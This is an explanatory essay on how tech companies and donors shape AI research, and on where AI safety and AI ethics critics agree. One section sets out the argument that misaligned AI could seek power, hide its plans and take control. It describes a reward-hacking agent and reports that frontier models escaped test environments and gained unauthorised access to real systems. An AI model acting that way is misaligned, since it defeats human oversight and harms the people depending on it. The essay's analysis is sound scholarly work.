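# Corporate and donor power over AI research: where AI safety critics and AI ethics critics agree and differ

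## The two groups of critics and the concern about superintelligence

A small number of technology companies and philanthropic funders influence what artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study, what they publish and which dangers they warn the public about. Two groups of critics object to this influence. AI ethics critics focus on harms that AI systems and companies cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI safety critics fault the companies mainly for risking a catastrophe with more advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The two groups often blame the same companies but disagree about what those companies are doing wrong.

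On 1 October 2026 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the best-known AI ethics critics, dismissed AI company executives' talk of superintelligent machines as marketing. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said in an interview with Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Regulatory capture means that regulation ends up serving the industry it regulates. About three weeks earlier Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a public post accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He anticipated the marketing explanation and rejected it, writing that executives admit to more fear in private than to the press.

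Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, not on safety, but people who did work on safety supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10% over the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger thought the company was trying its best, but conceded that it did not yet have a plan for getting AI systems that are more capable than people to obey their creators. Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team there, asked for more transparency and independent safeguards, as The New Indian Express reported in *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026). Gebru and Coxon agree that the companies behave irresponsibly, but they draw opposite conclusions from the companies' own warnings.

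### Where the two groups come from

Both fields have older roots, but *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates their formation to the mid-2010s, when organisations began putting AI systems to practical use. Roytburg and Miller write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) that AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, date from 2018. AI ethics researchers ask whether a hiring algorithm disadvantages women, who is liable when an automated decision goes wrong, under what conditions people label the data that models learn from, and whose opinions a chatbot repeats. On the last question, Gebru says in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the models learn from the internet, which "represents hegemonic views". She founded the Distributed AI Research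 Institute, an independent organisation that does research rooted in communities, and told Satyanarayana in *Timnit Gebru* (2026) that the incentives for research need to come from somewhere other than corporations or the military.

AI safety started with philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into practical research problems, such as how to stop a system from scoring well on its measure of success without doing the task, and how people can supervise work too extensive for them to check. Its first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár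 and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that the field has no peer-reviewed conference wholly its own. Much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts. Nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies employ safety researchers, so not every safety researcher is an AI safety critic. Hubinger, for example, shares most of Coxon's fears and still works at Anthropic.

Each side has a complaint about the other. AI ethics critics make the distraction argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from harms AI causes now. In the other direction, engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Financial interests and competition also contribute to the dispute, though *Measuring the Machine* (2026) rejects them as the sole explanation.

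Many people belong to both groups, and far more belong to neither. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for work on AI safety or AI ethics and kept 6,442, about 6%.

### The argument about misaligned superintelligence

Reduced to its essentials, the case for worrying about loss of control has four premises:

1. People cannot state exactly what they want from an AI system, so training may leave it with goals that nobody intended. This is misalignment.
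2. Whatever its goals, a system will usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and has more resources and influence.
3. AI capability may grow fast, especially once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors.
4. By the time people notice that a system is misaligned, it may be able to stop them from correcting it.

If all four hold, humanity could permanently lose control. The system only has to pursue its goal competently when people are in the way, and it doesn't need to hate people or be conscious to do that.

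Small experiments support the premise about goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. In another case the reward was correct, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. It had trained on opening chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

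The premise about resources is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final aims, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes from this that a misaligned system capable of disempowering humanity will do so, because power helps with most goals and disempowering humanity would bring a great deal of it.

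Speed matters because it leaves less time for correction. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that industry leaders say AI systems that essentially design and train the next generation are close. But the argument does not depend on a sudden jump. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version, as Thorstad sets it out, has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and none of them concerns speed. Correction might fail even at a slow pace, because researchers still struggle to interpret the inner workings of large models, and a system that planned to take power would have every reason to hide the plan.

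Thorstad thinks the argument fails at instrumental convergence. Even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower everyone permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned, but misalignment that small is harmless. The argument works only if a system gives almost no weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so much that the loss of human control barely matters by comparison. Thorstad also notes that the clearest examples of goals gone wrong come from very simple systems. When he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave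 sensible moral reasons.

The logical point is good, but the chatbot's answer is weaker evidence, because it shows what a model can say about human values, not what a model does while working on a task. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These episodes make it harder to infer safe conduct from sensible answers, though none came close to a bid for permanent control over humanity.

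Several theorists have also tried to prove that agents with most kinds of goal will seek power, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that no satisfactory general proof exists yet. It adds that critics have shown that the claim lacks support but have not shown that it is false. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction, a judgement that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites three years later. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. His figure and Hubinger's are best read as personal judgements by well-placed people, because there is no record of past superintelligences to calculate from.

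Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, helped turn this worry into a funded field. Its supporters often compare expected losses, multiplying the size of each loss by its probability. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people therefore equals 800 million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. Many in the movement do count them, and then even a tiny reduction in the risk can outweigh large benefits to people alive today. Roytburg and Miller judge that effective altruism has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that everyone in the field puts the far future first, and someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade can be alarmed without doing so.

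The dispute centres on frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021 and have since presented it as the more safety-minded firm. Fortune reported that by September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public while racing each other and Chinese developers. That February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that stopping alone would leave the industry to less cautious rivals. Every competitor can make the same argument about the others, and if they all believe it, none will slow down. Coxon calls the decision to enter this race "a hubristic gamble".

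### How far apart the groups are

In a December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between the two groups. They collected papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety, covering 2020 to 2025. A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords narrowed these to 11,831. Many of the matches were irrelevant, with false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics in a hand-labelled test. They therefore used a language model to read titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left the 6,442 papers.

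Each remaining paper's score was its number of safety keyword matches divided by its total number of keyword matches. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. Authors were scored the same way, using all their papers together. In the network analysis, which covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, 83.1% of co-authorship links join people from the same group.

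Part of this separation comes from how authors are labelled. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so they tend to get the same label. An author labelled purely safety can never have written a paper with one labelled purely ethics, because any keyword in the joint paper would make one of them mixed. Every link between the two sides must therefore involve a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay inside the group. Those two numbers yield exactly the headline 83.1% if the count has only two categories, which suggests that mixed authors were assigned to one side or the other. Random pairing between two groups of that size would keep roughly half of all links inside a group, so some real separation probably remains, but its size can't be determined from the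 study.

Their other main figure needs more correction. According to the abstract, 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the fields. The underlying table is about authors, and the best-connected 5% of them appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and links between safety and ethics depend on them hardly more than other links do. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% that random labels would give, but they connect only 15.0% of pairs *within* ethics.

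Co-authorship is also weak evidence of agreement, because people often write papers with colleagues in the same department or on the same grant. A fairness researcher and a specialist in model oversight might want the same law without ever having met, and two co-authors of a paper on robustness might disagree about extinction. The keywords sort papers by topic, so a study of jailbreaking (getting a chatbot past its safeguards) counts as safety whatever its authors think of superintelligence. Campaigners, lawyers and journalists make much of the public argument but do not appear in the data. Roytburg and Miller describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation, which need not mean that ideas don't pass between the two groups.

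Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose paper first appeared in March 2026, looked at what researchers write instead of whom they write with. They assembled 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model rate how far each one engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. From the ratings they assigned each paper to one of four modes:

| Mode | What it means | Papers |
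|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No substantive engagement with the other field | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field while pursuing a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Mapping disagreements and looking for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 |

Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, while safety papers were more likely to show coexistence and bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their ratings cannot detect refusal, so the 95.4% figure does not measure how often it happens. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest mark for engagement, and someone proposing a new fairness metric has little reason to bring up rogue superintelligence. Open hostility is rare in print, appearing in 32 papers, or less than 1%.

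They propose connecting the two fields through shared problems, without trying to merge the communities or their philosophies. Merging the communities might be neither possible nor desirable, they argue, since separate lines of inquiry have value. But both fields already work on some of the same problems, and they can cooperate on these without agreeing about extinction. Researchers in both want to know why a model produced a given output, ethics researchers so that people can understand and contest an automated decision, and safety researchers so that they can monitor and control the model. Both groups also worry about weak governance and about inflated benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to advertise their models.

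Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that private funding and lobbying may be the main causes of the hostility between AI safety and AI ethics, but they cannot test this because their method covers only the contents of papers. Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations.

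## How companies shape which AI questions get studied

Readers can rarely tell from a paper why its authors chose the topic. Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which questions researchers study, without dictating the answers. A company has this power over AI research if researchers need something it controls, such as grants, computing power or user data, and its choices about who gets it change what the field works on.

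Companies can influence which questions get studied without fraud or censorship. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. One is industrial distraction. Coca-Cola, for example, funded extensive research into the link between a sedentary lifestyle and obesity. Even if every study was honest, correct and freely published, people would still hear more about exercise than about sugar. The other is industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. The extra money helps them publish more and win promotion, so over time their approach takes up more of the field.

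Ordinary influence is hard to separate from agenda-setting. When a company publishes a better training method and thousands of researchers adopt it, they may do so because it works, which is ordinary influence. It is agenda-setting if they would rather study something else but can't get the money, data or computers for it. Most available statistics count papers, authors and citations, and these counts can be similar in both cases.

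### Four channels

Companies' most visible influence on AI research comes through their computing power. Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a university cluster that stayed the same size for three years would have fallen behind by a factor of about 36. Developers of the most capable models also increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. A 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson had already described industry's lead in computing power, data and skilled researchers. Chesterman and Loy conclude in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier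 and should concentrate on judging and curating knowledge.

Companies also shape research by controlling data, which is scarce for a different reason than computing power. A university with enough money can buy more computers, but only the company has the full logs of what people ask its chatbot and what the chatbot answers. There is a precedent in social media, where most companies gave researchers extensive access to their data in the mid-2010s and have since restricted it. If control over computing and data shapes the agenda, researchers without company ties should rarely publish studies that need a huge training run or private logs, and the number of such studies they publish should rise or fall soon after a company opens or closes access.

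Company grants can steer research in two ways. Recipients may drift towards topics the funder likes, or the funder may pick people who already work on them. One could detect drift by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one, to see whether their topics diverge afterwards. Selection would show up as a difference between the winners' past topics and those of the whole applicant pool. Philanthropic donors can steer research in the same ways.

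Companies also hire academics or share them through joint appointments, in which a professor keeps a university post while working part-time for a company. Academics who leave take with them a research programme and the students who would have joined it, while those in joint posts bring the company's problems and access to its computers into the university. The best test of whether joining a company changes what researchers study would follow the same people before and after they join, alongside similar colleagues who never did. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) proposes a before-and-after comparison of this kind but does not carry it out.

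Finally, a company can use a model for weeks or months before anyone outside gets access to it. During that time, its own staff decide which questions the model works on. This influence shows up in results that no outsider could have attempted, on problems that only the company could choose. A company can also suppress what its staff discover, but that is censorship rather than control over which questions get studied.

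### Funding, citations and company co-authors

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looks for company grants in the funding records of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. These records come mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, while public bodies and non-profits funded about half of all the papers in the set. The company figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and companies can also support research with computing time or access to a model.

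To measure how much attention these papers receive, Gnewuch and Ruas introduce the Citation Preference Ratio. It divides the citations that a group of papers actually gets by the number it would get if citations were proportional to the group's size:

CPR = C / E, where E = (all citations) × (papers in the group) / (all papers)

Suppose a field has 1,000 papers with 10,000 citations between them, and companies funded 100 of the papers. A proportional share for those 100 would be 1,000 citations. If they have 1,500, the ratio is 1.5, which means researchers cite them 50% more than their number would suggest. But suppose one of the 100 describes a software library that everybody uses, and it accounts for 600 of the citations. Without it, the other 99 have 900 citations where about 932 would be proportional, and the ratio drops to 0.97. Gnewuch and Ruas point to PyTorch, a machine learning library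 created by Meta, as the kind of tool that attracts citations to industry papers.

In the real data, the ratio for company-funded papers rose from 2019 and passed 1 by 2021, although papers with no declared funding had a higher ratio until 2022. Medians are more informative because a few famous papers barely affect them. The median company-funded paper has 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none declared.

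Gnewuch and Ruas's most quotable result is less reliable. According to the abstract, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers in the group have at least *h* citations each. It is 570, 893 and 380 for the three groups respectively, so a paper with other funding needs 893 citations to count as highly cited, while an unfunded one needs only 380. The calculation also favours small groups. If every paper in a group were duplicated, along with its citations, the index would usually less than double, so the percentage would fall even though the typical paper was no better or worse. They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and read it as 13.3% of the variance.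 The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weaker still. Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but the excess is larger when publicly funded papers cite each other and when unfunded papers cite each other. Company-funded papers draw on a slightly narrower range of fields and cite slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years against 5.03 for unfunded papers. They also attract more citations, but this is as consistent with companies funding good researchers as with companies setting the research agenda.

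Research papers list company employees as authors more often than they list company grants. Bosten and Kleinberg labelled the affiliations of authors on 58,687 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. From 2000 to 2024, 27.65% of papers had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in only 11% of NLP papers. Part of the difference is that company employees have little reason to acknowledge a grant from their own employer.

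Only 2.68% of the papers had only industry authors, and roughly nine out of ten papers with a company author were collaborations with people outside industry. Universities and companies are therefore less separate in this field than they are usually pictured. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest because it could interfere with the author's judgement. They don't claim that it did, and they didn't compare the topics of papers with and without company authors. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions move to industry, but the estimate doesn't show whether moving changes what they study.

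### Which questions get less attention

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured the research agenda more directly by sorting papers by topic. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, mainly adjusting its behaviour and testing it. Bias, a central concern of AI ethics critics, had become mostly a university topic.

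Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with high-risk uses and effects of released systems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination (false model output stated as fact). Among papers on generative AI, 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched, with each paper divided among the institutions that contributed to it. This difference is not much evidence of corporate neglect, because universities hardly cover these topics either.

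The breakdown by topic is more revealing:

| Topic | University papers (of 3,578) | Company papers (of 1,527) | University share | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors at twice the rate of universities, but about misinformation at a third of the universities' rate. Paying customers notice a wrong answer or a broken program, so companies have commercial reasons to study those failures, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small and a keyword search misses papers that use other words, but the pattern is what one would expect if business interests influenced the choice of topics. It also counts against the simpler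 charge that companies ignore everything that happens after release. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%).

Company papers also reach more readers. The five companies published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities, but their papers received 119,845 citations, compared with 78,858 for the universities' papers. A young researcher who looks for a topic in the most-cited work will therefore mostly find topics that companies chose.

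Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk, in which the model itself is the source of danger. AI ethics critics can take this as support for the distraction argument. But "alignment" in these counts includes fine-tuning and training on human feedback, techniques that made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell. An AI safety critic could complain that much of this work improves products without making a superintelligence easier to control. So both groups have grounds to call the companies' research agenda commercial, though they would replace it with different ones.

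The imbalance is harder to correct because the companies hold the chat logs, incident reports and internal test results. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to study in public the harms their systems cause, since detailed logs could reveal bias or manipulation and expose a company to lawsuits. They add that academic partnerships typically give researchers limited access and require the company's approval before publication.

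Social media research, which has depended on company data for longer, offers a useful comparison. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. A reader could identify an industry tie from the paper itself in 20% of them. The team used public records of funding, employment and co-authorship to find ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules in 49% of the papers. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

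Under their broad definition, an author who wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee three years ago has a tie, even if the new paper is about Facebook. But public records miss a lot. When the team checked journal editors' CVs, they found that the public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any ties, and the best-connected tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Some of these people also decide what others can publish. Editors with recent ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor.

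The team also sorted the papers into five topics and checked whether industry ties were spread evenly among them. Ties were evenly spread across mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on how platforms work, but they received half as many citations each. Company money may have produced a large volume of work on a question that other scientists found less interesting. This is the closest any of these studies comes to observing agenda-setting directly, though the skew appears in two of the five topics.

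### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, for example, a company can choose which questions get studied even though it has no obvious stake in the answers. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which carries a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians outside OpenAI had no access to the model. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model, grouped into 372 families of results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

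The results matter to mathematicians. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The solutions cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. That is in line with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which puts the cost of finding ten earlier solutions with another, then-unreleased model at roughly $2,000 in total.

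At those prices, trying all 4,000 problems would cost roughly $400,000 to $4 million if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. A large research grant could cover that. Universities could not have paid to train the model, but once it existed, their mathematicians could not try their own problems on it because they lacked permission. OpenAI alone decided which problems the model would attempt and when to release the answers. A doctoral student elsewhere who had spent three years on one of the 372 had no say in either decision.

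Still, 4,000 problems are a lot, and the results span most broad areas of mathematics, so there is no sign that OpenAI favoured a few fields for its own benefit. A sweep like this is instead biased towards problems that someone can state precisely in a prompt, and it leaves out the slower work of finding good definitions and new questions. To check for a more deliberate bias, outsiders would need the complete list of problems, including the failures, and the prompts, which OpenAI published for only ten of the proofs.

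Mathematicians had tried to set terms beforehand. OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board. Nine mathematicians, including some of those approached as well as Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, instead formed an independent, unpaid group called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer, one of the nine, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members have signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from the usual duty of confidentiality.

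On 29 September, AGMAI asked AI companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The request opens its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI's members feared a "two-tier system" in which the companies outpace everyone else. They also asked companies to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts a week later. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits AGMAI's advice on how to release the results, and the company adopted procedures for corrections and citations. But AGMAI has no power over any company's decisions, so OpenAI could choose which advice to follow.

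OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on results produced by AI. These may help mathematicians understand the new proofs, but will also draw more of their time towards problems that OpenAI's model happened to solve. Later in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they call for lasting partnerships with companies, provided the mathematics community guides them.

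### Would the research exist without the companies?

The main objection to these concerns is that companies pay for good research that would otherwise not exist, and that a correlation between company ties and certain topics does not prove that the companies steered researchers.

Much of the research is good. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structure of proteins, which solved a problem that had frustrated biochemists for half a century. Chesterman and Loy describe that work as conceived, carried out and funded inside a company laboratory. But quality alone doesn't answer the complaint, because good research can still add up to a lopsided field, as the Coca-Cola example shows.

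Company involvement makes some new research possible, but it probably also displaces other research. No university could have trained OpenAI's mathematics model, and the 372 results might have taken decades without it. Most company-linked papers in language processing, however, have university co-authors who would presumably have written something else. Companies can increase a field's total funding, but a professor who spends a year on a question that suits a company has less time for other questions. Nobody has determined what those other questions were, or whether they were better.

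The point about correlation is the stronger half of the objection. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues say they cannot tell whether industry ties change scientists' priorities or whether companies seek out scientists who already share theirs. Researchers may also attract company money because they are famous. Topics can also go unstudied for reasons that have little to do with companies. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in academia, on why so few directly study AI's effects on people. Their biggest obstacles were a lack of time, funding and participants, and technically trained respondents tended to value such research less. This could explain why universities also publish so little on what happens after a model's release.

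However, this objection doesn't rule out corporate influence. If companies simply funded people who already agreed with them, the field's agenda would shift even if no scientist ever changed topic for a grant, as industrial selection predicts. To show that companies have no such effect, a study would have to find that the people they fund had the same range of interests before the funding as comparable people they don't fund. None of the studies of AI papers tested this.

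Correlations are mostly not needed to show that private data and unreleased models limit what outsiders can study. In September 2026, an outside mathematician could not put a question to OpenAI's new model, and a researcher without a chatbot's logs cannot study what is in them. It is uncertain how many studies this has prevented, because no database records those that researchers gave up on for lack of access.

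## What happens to critical research inside AI companies

Researchers at an AI company have access that outsiders lack, but their employer decides which findings they can publish. Much of this control is ordinary, since drug makers and car makers also check what their staff publish, mainly to protect patents and trade secrets.

The control becomes a public problem when the findings concern risks to people outside the company and nobody else can produce them. It is also a problem when a company presents its published research as evidence that its products are safe while withholding contrary results. Suppose a company runs twenty sound studies and ten find harm. If it publishes all ten reassuring studies but only two of the others, readers see harm in two of twelve studies instead of ten of twenty, even though each published study is honest.

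### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper was about the risks of ever larger language models, a technology Google was already using in its search engine. It argued that training such models uses a lot of energy, that the internet text behind them is too vast for anyone to document and over-represents dominant views, and that readers mistake fluent output for understanding. It used the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches words together by probability without any reference to meaning.

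In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's diversity efforts. On 2 December Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and cited the email as one reason for the speed. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

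Both descriptions are incomplete. Gebru had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, but Google chose when she left. Neither side disputes that managers would not let Google's researchers publish the paper as it stood, and that matters more than which word is used for her departure.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks. A peer reviewer could reasonably object to the missing research. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that internal reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. Google also could not easily argue that the paper revealed confidential information, because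 it was mostly a critical reading of published research.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at Google, and he promised a review. The company finished the review in February 2021 but did not publish its findings. That month it also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

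"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it and Mitchell's thinly disguised as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The controversy made it one of the most famous papers in the field, so the attempt to suppress it failed. But Gebru was prominent and had co-authors outside Google. Less famous researchers had fewer options. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers that year. Outsiders learned of those requests only because someone leaked them.

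### OpenAI's departures and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's safety researchers faced a different kind of control, over their computing power. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control a superintelligence, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, August 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

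Others left less visibly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune that only about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. In October OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, whose head, Miles Brundage, was leaving. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that OpenAI had given staff nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch.

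No one has identified a particular paper that OpenAI blocked in these months. A company that gives a team too little computing power doesn't need to block its papers, because the team will write fewer of them. Closing a team can also be a sensible reorganisation, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it is. The Superalignment case is clearer than most because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount of computing power, and the person in charge said he had trouble getting it.

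OpenAI also gave departing staff an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life and even from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which was often worth more than the rest of their savings. Obsolete's *End of an Era* dates the practice to 2019 at the latest and credits Kokotajlo with exposing it by refusing to sign and giving the details to the journalist Kelsey Piper at Vox. He said he had expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

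Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar clawback terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, the threat could work on anyone who didn't know that.

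On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of them signed anonymously. They asked companies for four commitments:

1. Not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away money.
2. To let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.
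3. To support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Their main argument was that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, but few regulations covered the risks that worried them, so an employee who reported something dangerous but legal might not be protected. Their list of risks ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so it covered the concerns of AI ethics critics as well as their own. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

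### Slower publication and louder resignations

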